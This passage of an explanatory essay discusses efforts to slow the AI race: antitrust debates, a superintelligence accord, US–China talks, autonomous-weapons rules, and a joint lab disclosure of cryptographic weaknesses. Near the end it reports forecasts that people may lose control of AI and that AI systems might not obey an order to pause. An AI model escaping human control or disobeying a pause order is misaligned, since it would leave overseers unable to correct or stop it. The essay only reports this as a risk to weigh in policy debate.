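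Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which is more than Amodei's essay requested. The administration criticized the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves the companies several ways to work together on safety, so they may not need an exemption for much of this work.

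Amodei's November proposal avoids most of the antitrust problem. If Congress ordered every developer to wait 60 days, the companies would not need to make an agreement among themselves, and American courts have long protected businesses that lobby jointly for a law. A law would also bind companies that would never have joined a voluntary pact. But the proposal depends on the government, which has so far preferred to let the companies regulate themselves.

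### Washington, Beijing and Geneva

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. It consists of voluntary internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei says the accord encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators, so it may spread that practice, but it does not limit how fast any company develops AI. Congress may be more willing to set limits. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses in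 January 2027, though Trump could still veto a bill.

Talks between the United States and China have produced less. Officials from the two countries held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't restrain what either side builds.

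Amodei wants Washington to keep talking with Beijing while keeping advanced chips out of China. He also writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. That makes Washington more likely to accept the plan but Beijing less likely to, because China would be agreeing to stay behind. A bargain will last only if both governments prefer it to racing, so China would probably want something in return, such as access to chips or a share of the benefits.

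American officials also accuse Chinese companies of "distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If Chinese progress depends heavily on this technique, a slowdown by the leading developers would slow Chinese companies too, which would weaken the usual objection that China would pull ahead.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a United Nations conference in Geneva decided to begin drafting rules for autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

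Meanwhile the Pentagon has been investing in autonomous weapons. Its Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. If governments keep fielding such weapons while they negotiate limits, their armies will have more to give up under any agreement.

### Why cryptography was easier

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the fiercest competitors, acted together. They announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the American government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Both will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. They said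 the weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) calls the joint statement rare. The statement also required some outside pressure. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government and the two companies coordinated their messages after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

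This was easier than a slowdown mainly because each company benefited from being careful whatever the other did, which is the reverse of a multipolar trap. A lab that published its method would expose its own systems and customers along with everyone else's. A lab that moved to safer cryptography would be better protected even if its rival did nothing.

There were also few parties, and they had a remedy ready, since American officials had approved the first post-quantum standards in 2024. The companies did not need to invent a rule, because security researchers have long told defenders about a flaw before telling the public. The government, which might have objected to a private pact between competitors, was involved from the start. A slowdown has none of these advantages. Nobody has agreed what counts as slow enough, and each company would lose revenue by slowing down and could gain customers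 by cheating.

The companies did not promise to slow the research that produced the discovery. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. They also noted that other countries have labs. If a third lab makes the discovery and publishes it, the companies' restraint will only have delayed its publication. But defenders need that time to replace the old cryptography, so restraint can be worthwhile here even if it is certain to fail eventually.

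### Is the trap holding?

Attempts to restrain the AI race have mostly failed to slow development. After more than three years of warnings, one company has accepted a short wait and a six-week delay, and no company has accepted a binding limit. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) saw the September agreement between the labs as a rare moment, but found that other forces were still pushing them to accelerate.

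This is still more restraint than the simplest version of the theory predicts, because a company that cared only about winning would not have delayed its next model. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news of the November plan. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company.

Growing fear of a disaster could do more, as the racing model illustrates. Suppose a company values winning at 100, and both a rival's victory and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is then 1. If an accident convinces it that a disaster would be much worse, say −100, a rival's victory is now halfway between disaster and winning, so its enmity falls to 0.5 even if it likes its rival no better. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, the risk in the earlier table would fall from 67% to 42%.

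Fear of a rival, unlike fear of the technology, makes agreement harder. More fear will therefore lead to more agreement only where people fear the technology more than they fear each other. Amodei expresses both fears in his essays. He wants to slow down because of accidents but refuses to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have brought American companies closer together, but there is much less sign that it has done the same for the American and Chinese governments.

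Other critics doubt that fear is the motive. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, thinks the companies have commercial reasons to stop spending billions on ever larger models. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of using doomsday fears to crush his competition.

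In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the most careful version of this criticism. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and he favours regulation. But he doubts that an industry should police itself, and he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down.

A leader gains if the race freezes while it is ahead, but the warning could still be true. It is more useful to look at the proposed terms. A cartel would want secrecy, protection from lawsuits and obstacles for newcomers. Amodei's November plan fits the collusion theory poorly because he proposes evaluators who can publish what they find and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A broad exemption for private talks fits the theory much better. Audits and long waits could still burden small companies more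 than large ones, but lawmakers could reduce that problem by applying the rules only to the most powerful models.

A slowdown might also be harmful even if everyone involved is honest. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 20 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people would kill 400 times as many. By this crude estimate, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than a quarter of a percentage point. That would be easy to achieve if companies used the year well. If the delay only let a more reckless developer take the lead, it could raise the risk of catastrophe as well as causing the 20 million deaths.

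The urgency of restraining AI depends on how soon it could improve itself without people. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about this. They disagreed about whether better AI could keep finding big improvements with a fixed supply of computing power. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that self-improvement leads to AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially.

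Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel's subtitle for the episode gives one reason: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause is hard to achieve and to repeat, so it makes sense to save it for when it will do the most good. Amodei said something similar about 2023. But Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. If he is right, by the time most people understand the danger, humans may no longer be able to make AI systems obey an order to pause.

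The two also disagreed about how well future AIs will treat people, and how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice. But they agreed that there is no adequate plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a treaty will be necessary. Governments took 13 years to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, so even someone who accepts Erdil's odds of 20% has good reason to support starting negotiations now.
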